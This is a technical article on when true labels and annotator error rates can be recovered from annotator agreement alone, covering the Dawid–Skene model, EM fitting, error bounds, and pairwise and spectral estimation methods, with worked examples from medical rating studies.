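# When true labels can be recovered from annotator agreement alone: identifiability in crowdsourcing and noisy-label aggregation

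## Hidden labels and what it means to identify them

Label aggregation is the problem of inferring the correct class of each item in a collection from the labels given by several fallible annotators, without any known answers. The annotators may be people, medical tests, written rules or trained classifiers. Statisticians call the problem identifiable when the pattern of agreement among annotators is enough to work out how accurate each one is and which labels are probably correct. Whether it is identifiable depends on the assumptions made, and if it isn't, labelling more items won't make it so.

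The usual starting point is Dawid and Skene (1979), who wanted to estimate the error rates of individual clinicians from patient records that contain no "true" response, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. Their data came from five anaesthetists judging how fit patients were for surgery. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), who distribute the data with their software, describe it in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*. The anaesthetists rated 45 patients on a four-point scale, using a standard form for each patient. One anaesthetist went through the forms three times, several weeks apart, and the others once each, giving seven ratings per patient.

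True labels are often unavailable. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, report that about a third of medical articles evaluating a diagnostic test had no well-defined gold standard, meaning an error-free reference method. Such a method is often too expensive, too risky for patients or unethical. If a study instead treats one observer's labels as the truth, such as the senior clinician's, that observer's mistakes inflate everyone else's apparent error rates. Machine learning has the same problem on a larger scale. The image collection ImageNet contains roughly 14 million annotations from about 25,000 online workers, according to Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*.

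### From true labels to votes

Suppose each item has a true label, which is one of $K$ classes. The prevalence of class $k$, written $d(k)$, is the share of items in that class. Each of $M$ annotators has a confusion matrix $A_m$, whose entry $A_m(j,k)$ is the probability that annotator $m$ reports $j$ when the true label is $k$. A perfect annotator's matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An anaesthetist who habitually rates patients one grade sicker than they are has a matrix whose largest entries are just off the diagonal.

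With two classes, positive and negative, two numbers determine an annotator's confusion matrix: the probability $b$ of labeling a positive item positive (in medicine, the sensitivity) and the probability $a$ of labeling a negative item positive (one minus the specificity). The simpler one-coin model gives each annotator a single accuracy, the same for every class.

Nobody sees the prevalence or the confusion matrices. What an analyst sees is a table of vote patterns: how often all annotators reported class 1, how often only the third dissented, and so on through all $K^M$ combinations. The long-run frequencies in that table are the joint distribution of votes. In Dawid and Skene's model they follow from the hidden quantities by a single formula:

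$$P(v_1,\dots,v_M)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} d(k)\prod_{m=1}^{M}A_m(v_m,k).$$

The frequency of a pattern of votes is a sum with one term for each class. Each term is the prevalence of the class multiplied by the probability, for every annotator, that they give the label the pattern assigns to them when the item belongs to that class.

Multiplying the chances is valid only if the votes are conditionally independent, meaning that among items with the same true label, knowing one annotator's vote doesn't help predict another's. Attaching the right names to the classes also requires assuming that annotators are better than chance, meaning that an annotator is more likely to report "positive" when the true label is positive than when it is negative ($b > a$).

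### The definition

The parameter $\theta$ consists of the hidden quantities, which are the prevalences and all the confusion matrices, and $P_\theta$ is the vote distribution that the formula gives for $\theta$. The model is identifiable if $P_\theta = P_{\theta'}$ only when $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the same up to renaming the classes.

The exception is unavoidable because reordering the entries of $d$ and the columns of every confusion matrix in the same way only reorders the terms of the sum in the formula. With $K$ classes there are $K!$ such versions, and all of them predict identical votes. With two classes, the swap exchanges $a$ and $b$ for every annotator and replaces the prevalence by its complement. A fitted model therefore returns latent classes, which are groups of items that behave alike, and deciding which group is "fit for surgery" requires information other than the votes.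 A latent class also may not correspond to a true label at all. Ibrahim and colleagues mention sentiment analysis and artistic evaluation as areas where an objective correct label may not exist.

A quick test of identifiability, set out by Walter and Irwig, compares the number of unknowns in a model with the number of free frequencies in the vote table. A model fails if it has more unknowns than free frequencies. For two classes and $M$ annotators there are $2M+1$ unknowns, and since the frequencies must sum to one, $2^M-1$ of them are free. One annotator gives three unknowns and one free frequency, two give five and three, and three give seven of each. Two annotators are still too few when there are more classes. On a four-point scale they give 27 unknowns and 15 free frequencies, whereas three annotators give 39 and 63. Passing the test does not prove that a model is identifiable, because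 having enough equations does not guarantee a unique solution.

The "one-to-one" requirement can be relaxed to allow exceptions. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008) observe that some models with hidden classes are not identifiable at particular parameter values but work well in practice at most others. For example, if one of three annotators votes at random, that annotator's votes are pure noise, and the other two are in the same position as a pair on their own. Mathematicians call a model generically identifiable when the parameter values that break uniqueness form a set of zero volume among all possible values.

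### Two annotators who agree on 68% of items

The smallest interesting failure needs only two annotators and two equally common classes. Let their errors be independent given the true label, and let each have one accuracy for both classes, $p_1$ and $p_2$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

$$p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

If both annotators are 80% accurate, they agree on 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 of items. If one is 95% accurate and the other 70%, the agreement rate is 0.665 + 0.015 = 0.68. If both are 20% accurate, it is 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68. In all three cases, both annotators say "positive" on 34% of items, both say "negative" on 34%, and each of the two kinds of disagreement occurs on 16%. The full vote tables are identical, so more items would not help distinguish them.

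The choice matters a good deal for what one should believe about an item:

| Accuracies | Predicted agreement | Shared label is right when they agree | Annotator 1 is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 80% | 68% | 94% | 50% |
| 95% and 70% | 68% | 98% | 89% |
| 20% and 20% | 68% | 6% | 50% |

The pair at 20% is the pair at 80% with the classes renamed. The definition of identifiability allows this ambiguity, and assuming that annotators are better than chance removes it. But no renaming turns 80% and 80% into 95% and 70%, so identifiability fails even if both annotators are certain to be better than chance.

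These examples belong to a continuous family. Let $\delta = 2p-1$ be an annotator's informedness, which is zero for random voting and one for perfect voting. The agreement rate then equals $(1+\delta_1\delta_2)/2$, so the votes determine only the product $\delta_1\delta_2$, here 0.36. The possible pairs of accuracies range from 100% and 68%, through 80% each, to 68% and 100%, and all fit the votes equally well. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, construct the same kind of family with a product of 0.24 and note that longer optimization cannot restore the missing information. Software run on such data will still report two accuracies, but they depend on its starting values or on prior assumptions.

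Without the assumption of balanced classes, the vote table doesn't determine the prevalence either. Suppose 36% of items are positive, and each annotator labels as positive 90% of the positives and 27.5% of the negatives. The vote table is again 34, 16, 16 and 34.

Information from outside the votes can sometimes identify the annotators' accuracies. For example, suppose 80% of the items in a second group are positive and the annotators' accuracies are unchanged. If both are 80% accurate, each now says "positive" on 68% of items, up from 50%. If they are 95% and 70% accurate, their rates rise to 77% and 62%, so the better annotator's rate rises 2.25 times as much. That ratio equals the ratio of their informedness values as long as the two groups have different prevalences. Hui and Walter introduced this design for diagnostic tests in 1980 and applied it to two tuberculosis tests in two populations.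 Hanada and Futami give the algebra that recovers all six unknowns from the six free frequencies. The design works only if each annotator's error rates are the same in both groups.

### Identifiability, estimation and label recovery

Identifiability, estimation and label recovery are easily confused. The parameters are identifiable if the exact vote distribution, which only infinitely many items would reveal, determines them. Estimation concerns how accurately the parameters can be estimated from a finite number of items. Label recovery concerns how often the best guess at a single item's label is right. Identifiable parameters may still be estimated poorly, and well-estimated parameters may still leave many labels wrong.

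Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019) recount in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* that Dawid and Skene estimated their model with expectation-maximization, an iterative algorithm, before anyone had worked out when the model was identifiable. Dawid and Skene's own data show how different estimating a model can be from establishing that it is identifiable. With five anaesthetists and a four-point scale, the model has 63 unknowns, which they estimated from 45 patients. Walter and Irwig expected such estimates to be very unstable except in very large samples.

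Estimating the frequency of a pair of votes to within $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ jointly labelled items, so halving the permitted error requires about four times as many. Small errors matter more when annotators are weak, because their agreement rate is close to chance. Two annotators who are each right 55% of the time agree on 50.5% of balanced items, compared with 50% for two who guess at random, and it takes about 40,000 items for that gap to equal two standard errors.

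An example from Walter and Irwig's review shows both estimation and label recovery. Three radiologists independently read the chest X-rays of 1,692 men employed in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs. All three found it in 34 men, and none found it in 1,513. With three readers and two classes, there are seven unknowns and seven free frequencies. The fitted prevalence was 5.4%. The fitted error rates appear below, next to the rates calculated by treating the majority opinion as the truth.

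| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-negative rate, fitted model | 23.5% | 35.6% | 25.1% |
| Standard error, in percentage points | 11.2 | 17.1 | 11.9 |
| False-negative rate, majority as truth | 14.5% | 25.0% | 15.8% |
| False-positive rate, fitted model | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| False-positive rate, majority as truth | 1.4% | 3.7% | 1.3% |

The standard errors on the false-negative rates are large for a study of this size because, by the model's estimate, only about 91 of the men had the condition, and only those men provide information about missed cases. The false-positive rates are estimated from about 1,600 men and have standard errors of half a percentage point or less.

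Now suppose the fitted rates were exactly right. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each true label for one man:

$$P(\text{class } k \mid \text{votes}) \propto d(k)\prod_{m}A_m(v_m,k),$$

and choosing the class with the highest value minimizes the expected number of mistakes. A man whom two readers call positive has roughly a 95% chance of having thickened pleura, or better. If only Reader 1 calls him positive the chance is 27%, and if only Reader 2 does, 6%. The best guess for a man with one positive reading is therefore "negative", and about 17 of the 91 true cases end up among the men so labelled. More X-rays from other men would sharpen the rates but would not bring those 17 back. That would take more, or better, readings of the same men.

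### Majority voting as a baseline

The simplest way to aggregate labels is to give each item the label that most annotators chose. This requires no parameter estimates, but only because it treats annotators as equally good and independent, an assumption that Ibrahim and colleagues, in their 2024 survey, describe as implicit in the method. When classes are balanced and annotators have equal, better-than-chance accuracy under the one-coin model, majority voting picks the same label as Bayes' rule, because Bayes' rule then gives every vote the same weight. For example, if three independent annotators are each 80% accurate, the majority label is correct for 89.6% of items.

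Majority voting can do worse than a single annotator when accuracies differ. If three annotators have accuracies of 95%, 60% and 60%, the majority is right 81.6% of the time, which is worse than using the strongest annotator alone. For two balanced classes, the optimal weight for the vote of an annotator with accuracy $p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. This gives about 2.9 for the strong annotator and 0.4 for each weak one, so the two weak annotators together cannot outvote the strong one. Using these weights requires knowing the accuracies, which must be recovered from the votes when there are no gold labels.

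Majority voting can also produce the best available labels and still misjudge the annotators' error rates. For the radiologists, it picks the same label as Bayes' rule for every pattern of votes, yet its estimates of their false-negative rates are about ten points lower than the fitted model's. Majority voting calculates these rates only over the 76 men with at least two positive readings. Reader 1 dissented on 11 of them, which gives a rate of 14.5%. Men with thickened pleura whom two or three readers missed are counted as healthy, so those misses are left out. The fitted model accounts for them by assuming conditional independence. Walter and Irwig note that the figures are also consistent with correlated errors between Readers 1 and 3. The table can't show which explanation is right, because the model uses all seven frequencies to estimate seven unknowns.

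## The Dawid–Skene model and how it is fitted

To fit the Dawid–Skene model, an analyst looks for the prevalences and confusion matrices that make the observed votes most probable. Write $v_{nm}$ for the label that annotator $m$ gave to item $n$. If the $N$ items are independent of one another, the probability of the whole table of votes is

$$L(d,A)=\prod_{n=1}^{N}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K} d(k)\prod_{m=1}^{M}A_m(v_{nm},k).$$

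The likelihood is a product with one factor per item. Each factor is the probability of the item's observed labels given each possible true class, summed over the classes and weighted by their prevalence. Within each class, that probability is a product over the labels the item received, so an annotator who skips the item contributes no terms and one who labels it three times contributes three. The model can therefore handle the uneven numbers of ratings in the anaesthetists' data, though it assumes that one person's three ratings of a patient are independent given the patient's true category.

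Maximum likelihood assigns 18 of those 45 patients to category 1, 19 to category 2, five to category 3 and three to category 4. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020) refitted the model with priors on the parameters and estimated the prevalences of the four categories at 37%, 41%, 14% and 7%.

The fit can disagree with a majority vote, as it does for one patient. The anaesthetist who rated everyone three times chose category 3 each time, and the other four chose 4, 3, 3 and 4. Five of the seven ratings are 3, yet the fit puts the patient in category 4. The second anaesthetist, who chose 4 here, used that category for only three patients, the same three that the fit places there. The estimated chance that this anaesthetist rates a category-3 patient as 4 is therefore zero, which rules out category 3 whatever the others chose. But that estimate is based on only five category-3 patients, so it is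 weak evidence of how the anaesthetist rates such patients.

The confusion matrices can be interesting in themselves. Skene also took part in a larger study, *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments* (Wilson, Williams and colleagues, 1980), in which ten anaesthetists judged 200 patients. The study estimated each patient's "true" category by maximum likelihood, compared each anaesthetist with the consensus, and placed the anaesthetists on a scale from optimism to pessimism.

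### The most probable label

When the parameters are known, Bayes' rule picks out the most probable label. Ibrahim and colleagues write the rule with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_k\Big[\log d(k)+\sum_{m}\log A_m(v_m,k)\Big].$$

Take two equally common classes, "yes" and "no", and three annotators with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. The first says yes and the other two say no. These votes have probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the true label is yes, and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is no. The odds in favour of yes are

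$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^2=9\times\left(\frac23\right)^2=4,$$

so yes has probability 0.8, against the majority. Prevalence can reverse the answer. If only 10% of items are yes, the odds fall to 4/9 and yes has probability 0.31.

With full confusion matrices, each report adds a different amount to the score of every class, so the rule isn't a weighted vote. If an annotator habitually rates patients one grade too high, a report of "3" may be stronger evidence for class 2 than for class 3.

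### Expectation-maximization, step by step

If the true labels were known, we could estimate the confusion matrices by counting, and if the confusion matrices were known, we could compute the label probabilities with Bayes' rule. Expectation-maximization (EM) starts from a guess at the labels or the parameters and alternates between these two calculations, using its current estimates in place of the known values.

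The E-step takes the current parameters as correct and computes the probability $q_{nk}$ that item $n$ belongs to class $k$:

$$q_{nk}=\frac{d(k)\prod_m A_m(v_{nm},k)}{\sum_{l}d(l)\prod_m A_m(v_{nm},l)}.$$

The M-step takes those probabilities as correct and re-estimates the parameters by counting. An item that is 70% likely to be in class 1 counts as 0.7 of a class-1 item:

$$d(k)=\frac1N\sum_n q_{nk},\qquad A_m(j,k)=\frac{\sum_{n:\,v_{nm}=j}q_{nk}}{\sum_n q_{nk}}.$$

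The three annotators above can serve as an example. With accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 and balanced classes, they would on average produce the following votes on 100 items:

| Vote pattern | Items |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 34 |
| Annotator 1 is outvoted | 18 |
| Annotator 2 is outvoted | 24 |
| Annotator 3 is outvoted | 24 |

Suppose an analyst has only this table, uses the one-coin model and fixes the prevalence at one half. In the M-step, an annotator's new accuracy is then simply the average probability that their label is right. If the analyst starts by taking the majority label as true, annotator 1 counts as right on 82 items and annotators 2 and 3 on 76 each.

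In the first E-step, the odds that a unanimous label is right are 4.56 × 3.17 × 3.17, or about 46 to 1, a probability of 0.979. When annotator 1 is outvoted, the majority is right with probability 0.688. When annotator 2 or 3 is outvoted, it is right with probability 0.82. The M-step then gives annotator 1 an accuracy of

$$\frac{34(0.979)+18(0.312)+48(0.82)}{100}\approx 0.78.$$

The same calculation gives annotators 2 and 3 an accuracy of 0.70. Later rounds continue as follows:

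| | Annotator 1 | Annotators 2 and 3 | Chance that annotator 1 is right when outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-vote start | 82% | 76% | 31% |
| After round 1 | 78% | 70% | 41% |
| After round 5 | 77% | 64% | 51% |
| After round 10 | 78% | 63% | 55% |
| Limit | 90% | 60% | 80% |

By round 5 the fit gives annotator 1 more weight than the other two combined, but annotator 1's estimate takes several hundred rounds to come within one percentage point of 90%. Dawid and Skene called EM a "slow but sure" way to reach maximum-likelihood estimates.

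### Where EM stops

*Spectral Methods meet EM* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) explains that each EM update raises the likelihood, but the likelihood can have several peaks, and different starting points can lead to different ones. EM stops when the labels and the confusion matrices are consistent with each other, and more than one combination may meet this condition.

EM falls into such a trap on the anaesthetists' data if the analyst starts by counting each patient wholly in the category that received the most ratings. Only one patient has a majority of 4s, and all seven of that patient's ratings are 4. The first M-step therefore estimates a zero probability that any anaesthetist gives a category-4 patient another rating. Every other patient received at least one rating below 4, so every later E-step gives them zero probability of being in category 4. EM finishes with one patient in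 that category. A solution with three patients in category 4 has a likelihood more than ten times higher, but EM cannot reach it from this start. Splitting each patient among the categories in proportion to their ratings at the start avoids the zeros.

Gao and Zhou (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, address the same problem in the one-coin model, where an accuracy estimate that reaches 0 or 1 stays there. Their "projected" EM keeps every estimate between $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ for a small $\lambda$, and they mention a prior on the accuracies as an alternative. Analysts also run EM from several random starts and keep the solution with the highest likelihood. Zhang and colleagues instead compute a starting point with spectral methods.

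EM fails completely if every item starts with equal probabilities for all classes. The M-step then gives each annotator the same distribution of reports in every class, so the votes carry no information about the classes and the E-step returns the same equal probabilities.

The starting point also determines which name EM gives to each class. In the 100-item example, swapping the names turns accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60% into 10%, 40% and 40%. EM reaches the higher accuracies when it starts from the majority labels, because the annotators' initial accuracies, measured against their own majority, average above one half. When it starts from the minority labels, every round gives the same results with the names swapped. Starting from the majority labels usually gets the names right because most crowds are better than chance. But EM would still estimate 90%, 60% and 60% if the true accuracies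 were 10%, 40% and 40%, so its estimates can't be used to check whether a crowd is better than chance.

Convergence doesn't show that a model is identifiable either. For the two annotators who agree on 68% of balanced items, EM stays at accuracies of 80% and 80% if it starts there, and likewise at 95% and 70%. An analyst who always starts with equal accuracies above one half will get 80% and 80% every time, and may mistake that consistency for evidence that the model is identifiable. If different starting points lead to parameters that have the same likelihood but differ by more than a renaming of the classes, the data do not determine the parameters. The model may still be unidentifiable when every run reaches the same parameters, because the starting points may have been too similar.

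### Simpler and richer versions

Full confusion matrices need a lot of data, so researchers often restrict them. Pullin and colleagues' software includes a version with class-specific accuracy, in which each annotator has one accuracy per class and spreads their errors evenly over the wrong labels. The one-coin model goes further and uses the same accuracy for every class. For five annotators on a four-point scale, the restrictions make a large difference:

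| Model | Numbers per annotator | Total, including prevalences |
|---|---|---|
| Full confusion matrix | 12 | 63 |
| Class-specific accuracy | 4 | 23 |
| One-coin | 1 | 8 |

With two classes, class-specific accuracy is the same as the full model, since there is only one wrong label to choose. With more classes on an ordered scale, the simpler model ignores how far apart the categories are. Anaesthetists who disagree are usually one category apart, but a model that spreads errors evenly gives a category-1 patient the same probability of being rated 4 as of being rated 2.

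The spammer–hammer model is a special case of the two-class one-coin model. Each annotator is either a "hammer", who is always right, or a "spammer", who guesses and is right half the time. It is too simple to describe most real crowds, but theorists use it because finding a few good annotators among many useless ones is one of the hardest cases for aggregation.

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that an annotator is equally likely to mislabel every item in a class, however blurred the image or unusual the patient. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) relaxes this assumption by adding item-level effects for difficulty, for how well an item discriminates between strong and weak annotators, and for how easily someone could guess its label. Hard items also make annotators err together, so leaving difficulty out produces label probabilities that are too close to 0 or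 1, according to *Working Dawid-Skene example with simulation*, a post on the forum for the statistical software Stan.

### How quickly more annotators reduce the error

Suppose again that the accuracies are known, there are two balanced classes, and the one-coin model holds. The most probable label is wrong with probability

$$\frac12\sum_{v}\min\{P(v\mid\text{yes}),\,P(v\mid\text{no})\},$$

where the sum runs over all vote patterns. The smaller of two positive numbers is never larger than the square root of their product. Because the votes are conditionally independent, the resulting sum splits into one factor per annotator:

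$$P(\text{error})\le\frac12\prod_{m=1}^{M}2\sqrt{p_m(1-p_m)}=\frac12\prod_{m=1}^{M}\sqrt{1-\delta_m^2}\le\frac12\exp\Big(-\frac12\sum_{m=1}^{M}\delta_m^2\Big).$$

Here $\delta_m=2p_m-1$ is the annotator's informedness. The error falls exponentially in the number of annotators, provided that their average squared informedness does not shrink as the crowd grows. Because informedness is squared, weak annotators lower the bound much less than strong ones. The last bound guarantees an error of at most 1% with 22 annotators who are 80% accurate, or with 196 who are 60% accurate.

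*Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing* (Gao, Lu and Zhou, 2016) establishes the exact exponent of the optimal error rate for the Dawid–Skene model. This exponent is the number of annotators times their average Chernoff information, a measure of how easily their votes distinguish one class from another. In the case above, it is the exponent of the product of square roots. The number of annotators needed to reach an error of $\epsilon$ is roughly $\log(1/\epsilon)$ divided by the average Chernoff information. EM achieves the optimal rate if it starts from consistent estimates, which approach the true parameters as the data grow.

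In practice the accuracies are unknown, and Gao and Zhou ask how much the need to learn them costs. They analyse projected EM for two classes under the one-coin model, with every annotator labelling every item. Let $\bar\nu$ be the average squared informedness. Let $\bar\mu$ be the average accuracy after flipping the votes of anyone who is worse than chance and capping accuracies at $1-\lambda$. With probability approaching one as the number of items grows, the average labelling error is at most

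$$\exp\left(-\frac{M}{2}\max\left\{\bar\nu,\;(2\bar\mu-1)\log\frac{\bar\mu}{1-\bar\mu}\right\}\right).$$

The $\bar\nu$ term is the larger one when a few experts work among many guessers, and the $\bar\mu$ term when everyone is about equally good. The result holds for sufficiently large crowds and collections of items, under these conditions:

- The number of items $N$ lies between $M^2\log N$ and $e^M$. For 100 annotators, the lower limit is about 117,000 items.
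- The prevalence stays a fixed distance away from one half.
- The crowd is informative enough, with $\bar\nu$ at least $(\log M+\log N)/M$, and $\bar\nu$ is not too close to one.
- The average accuracy, before any flipping, is slightly above one half. Without this condition the bound still holds up to swapping the two labels.

Gao and Zhou need the prevalence condition because of how they start EM. They estimate each annotator's accuracy $p$ from how often the annotator says yes. With prevalence $\pi$, that rate is $\pi p+(1-\pi)(1-p)$, which equals one half for every $p$ when the classes are balanced, so it can't be used to estimate $p$. The model can still be identifiable with balanced classes, as the 100-item example shows.

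Under the same conditions, the largest error in any annotator's estimated accuracy is at most $2\sqrt{\log N/N}$ with high probability, which is about six percentage points for 10,000 items. In large samples the estimates are as precise as they would be if the true labels were known. The bound on labelling error also holds after a single round of EM, and later rounds don't improve the exponent. EM was slow in the example with three annotators, but it is fast here because a large crowd leaves little doubt about most items from the start.

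Gao and Zhou call their result minimax optimal because they also prove a lower bound on the worst-case error of any method. When $\bar\nu$ is below one half, every method has an average error of at least a constant times $\exp(-6M\bar\nu)$ for some crowd with that $\bar\nu$. For more accurate crowds, they give a similar bound based on $\bar\mu$. The exponents in the upper and lower bounds have the same form, but the constant is ½ in the upper bound and 6 in the lower, which amounts to a twelvefold difference in the number of annotators needed for a given error.

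They also compare the model with majority voting in a crowd where some annotators are always right and the rest guess. As the crowd grows, the error of majority voting approaches zero only if the number of experts grows faster than the square root of the crowd's size. If it grows exactly as the square root, the error approaches 16%, and if it grows more slowly, the error approaches 50%. In a crowd of 100 with ten experts, the majority is wrong on about 15% of items. The error of the Dawid–Skene estimator still falls exponentially in the number of experts, because experts agree with one another far more often than guessers do.

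Majority voting beats EM in another example, which Gao and Zhou credit to Nihar Shah. There are two types of item. Half the annotators are 80% accurate on the first type and guess on the second, and the other half do the reverse. With $M$ annotators, majority voting has an error of at most $\exp(-M/25)$ on both types with high probability. Suppose one type is rare, with 1,000 items in a million. EM gives each annotator a single accuracy, which the common items almost entirely determine, so it rates the specialists in the rare type as guessers and relies on the other annotators, who are guessing on the rare items. Gao and Zhou prove that, with probability at least 0.3, EM mislabels at least the equivalent of 125 items, however many annotators there are, as long as the number of items is large enough relative to the number of annotators.

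## Pairwise agreement and spectral methods

Expectation-maximization estimates the parameters iteratively and can converge to the wrong values. With two classes, they can be estimated more directly from the correlations between annotators' votes. If two annotators' errors are independent given the true label, their votes can be correlated only through that label, so the strength of the correlation depends on how well each annotator's votes track the label.

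### The covariance between two annotators

A positive vote counts as +1 and a negative vote as −1. Let $\psi_i$ be annotator $i$'s sensitivity and $\eta_i$ their specificity. Their balanced accuracy is the average of the two. Their informedness is $\delta_i=\psi_i+\eta_i-1$, which is twice the balanced accuracy minus one. For an annotator who is equally accurate on both classes, $\delta_i$ equals the earlier $2p-1$. Let $\pi$ be the share of positive items. From here on, $b=2\pi-1$ is the class imbalance, which is zero for balanced classes and close to 1 or −1 when one class is rare.

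Annotator $i$'s average vote is $2\psi_i-1$ on positive items and $1-2\eta_i$ on negative ones, a difference of $2\delta_i$. The covariance between two annotators has two parts: the covariance among items of the same class, and the covariance between the annotators' class averages. Conditional independence makes the within-class part zero. The other part is $\pi(1-\pi)$ times the product of the two differences, so

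$$c_{ij}=\pi(1-\pi)(2\delta_i)(2\delta_j)=(1-b^2)\,\delta_i\delta_j,$$

as Parisi, Strino and colleagues showed in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013). An annotator's leaning towards one answer has dropped out. Someone with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity has the same covariances with everyone else as someone with the two figures reversed.

Now put the covariances of all $M$ annotators in a square matrix. Away from the diagonal, its entries are those of $R=(1-b^2)\,\delta\delta^\top$, where $\delta$ is the list of informedness values. Every row of $R$ is a multiple of the same list, which is what it means for a matrix to have rank one. Multiplying $R$ by $\delta$ only rescales $\delta$, by the factor

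$$\lambda=(1-b^2)\sum_i\delta_i^2,$$

so $\delta$ is an eigenvector of $R$, and the only one with a nonzero eigenvalue. An analyst who computes this eigenvector from the votes and sorts its entries has ranked the annotators by balanced accuracy without seeing a single true label.

### The triplet formula

With three annotators there is no need to compute an eigenvector. Multiplying two of the covariances and dividing by the third cancels everyone except one annotator:

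$$\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}=(1-b^2)\,\delta_1^2.$$

When the classes are balanced, the right-hand side is simply $\delta_1^2$. Take three annotators with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, the same for both classes. Their informedness values are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Annotators 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Here the covariance is twice the agreement rate minus one, which gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then

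$$\delta_1^2=\frac{0.48\times0.32}{0.24}=0.64,\qquad \delta_2^2=\frac{0.48\times0.24}{0.32}=0.36,\qquad \delta_3^2=\frac{0.32\times0.24}{0.48}=0.16,$$

and the square roots are the right sizes. Their signs are another matter. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% give informedness values of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4, and every product of two is the same as before.

The signs of the covariances do show which annotators are on the same side of chance. If $c_{12}$ and $c_{13}$ are negative and $c_{23}$ is positive, annotator 1 is on the opposite side from the other two. The product of all three covariances is $(1-b^2)^3(\delta_1\delta_2\delta_3)^2$, which is never negative. So if exactly one covariance is negative, or all three are, by more than sampling error can explain, the annotators' errors are not conditionally independent.

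*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) applies this calculation to weak supervision, in which rules and rough classifiers label training data in place of people. The method averages the product of two votes without subtracting the means. Under the one-coin model, that average is $\delta_i\delta_j$ whatever the class balance, because two annotators agree equally often on both classes. An annotator usually belongs to many triplets, each giving a slightly different estimate, so the method takes the mean or median of these estimates. The software estimates its parameters 170 times faster on average than earlier weak-supervision systems because it solves small equations instead of running an iterative search.

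The formula divides by a covariance, which is close to zero when annotators are weak, so weak annotators require more data. In the example, with 1,000 items, the estimate of annotator 1's accuracy has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, compared with one point if gold labels were available for the same items. If all three annotators are 60% accurate, the standard error is nearly seven points, while their advantage over guessing is only ten points.

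### What pairs leave open

Choosing the overall sign takes an assumption about who is better than chance, as it did for EM. The class imbalance is a separate gap. When sensitivity and specificity may differ, pairs of votes cannot separate $1-b^2$ from the informedness values it multiplies. Two quite different crowds can produce the same agreement between every pair:

| | Crowd A | Crowd B |
|---|---|---|
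| Share of positive items | 50% | 61% |
| Annotator 1: sensitivity, specificity | 90%, 90% | 82%, 100% |
| Annotator 2: sensitivity, specificity | 80%, 80% | 74%, 87.5% |
| Annotator 3: sensitivity, specificity | 70%, 70% | 66%, 75% |
| Agreement of 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3 | 74%, 66%, 62% | 74%, 66%, 62% |
| All three say "positive" | 25.5% | 24.4% |

In both crowds, each annotator votes "positive" on half the items, and each pair of annotators has the same vote table in crowd A as in crowd B. The crowds differ only in how often particular combinations of three votes occur. All three annotators agree on 51% of items in both crowds. In crowd A, those items split evenly between "positive" and "negative", while in crowd B, 24.4% of all items are unanimously "positive" and 26.6% are unanimously "negative". Recovering the imbalance requires these three-way frequencies.

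Adding annotators doesn't resolve this ambiguity. You can change the class imbalance from $b$ to $b'$ without changing pairwise agreement by multiplying everyone's informedness by $\sqrt{(1-b^2)/(1-b'^2)}$ and then adjusting each person's sensitivity and specificity to keep their average vote unchanged. This works until someone's sensitivity or specificity reaches 100%, as annotator 1's specificity does in crowd B. The annotators' ranking stays the same because everyone's informedness changes by the same factor. A strong annotator narrows the range of possible crowds. But if the classes are balanced and the best annotator is only 60% accurate on each class, pairwise agreement is consistent with any share of positives from 4% to 96%, and with a balanced accuracy as high as 76% for that annotator.

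Pairwise agreement is also insufficient when fewer than three annotators are informative. If annotator 3 guesses at random, $c_{13}$ and $c_{23}$ are both zero, so the formula for annotator 1 becomes zero divided by zero, and annotators 1 and 2 can't be identified from their agreement with each other. If only one annotator is informative, every covariance is zero, so even a perfect annotator looks like another guesser in the pairwise data.

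### Comparing items instead of annotators

*Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Ghosh, Kale and McAfee, 2011) uses a spectral method to detect abusive comments from readers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It assumes the one-coin model and compares items rather than raters. For each pair of items, the method takes the number of raters who voted the same way on both and subtracts the number who voted differently. The expected difference is the sum of the raters' squared informedness, positive if the items have the same true label and negative if they don't. The leading eigenvector of the matrix of these differences is therefore close to the list of true labels, and the signs of its entries are the estimated labels.

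Here too, reversing all the signs fits equally well. Ghosh and colleagues resolve this by assuming that one known rater is right more than half the time, and choosing the version that agrees with that rater on more items. They don't need to know the rater's exact accuracy.

Let $\bar\nu$ again be the average squared informedness. For large enough numbers of raters $M$ and items $N$, the share of wrong labels is, with high probability, at most of the order

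$$\sqrt{\frac{\log M}{\bar\nu M}}+\frac{1}{\bar\nu N}.$$

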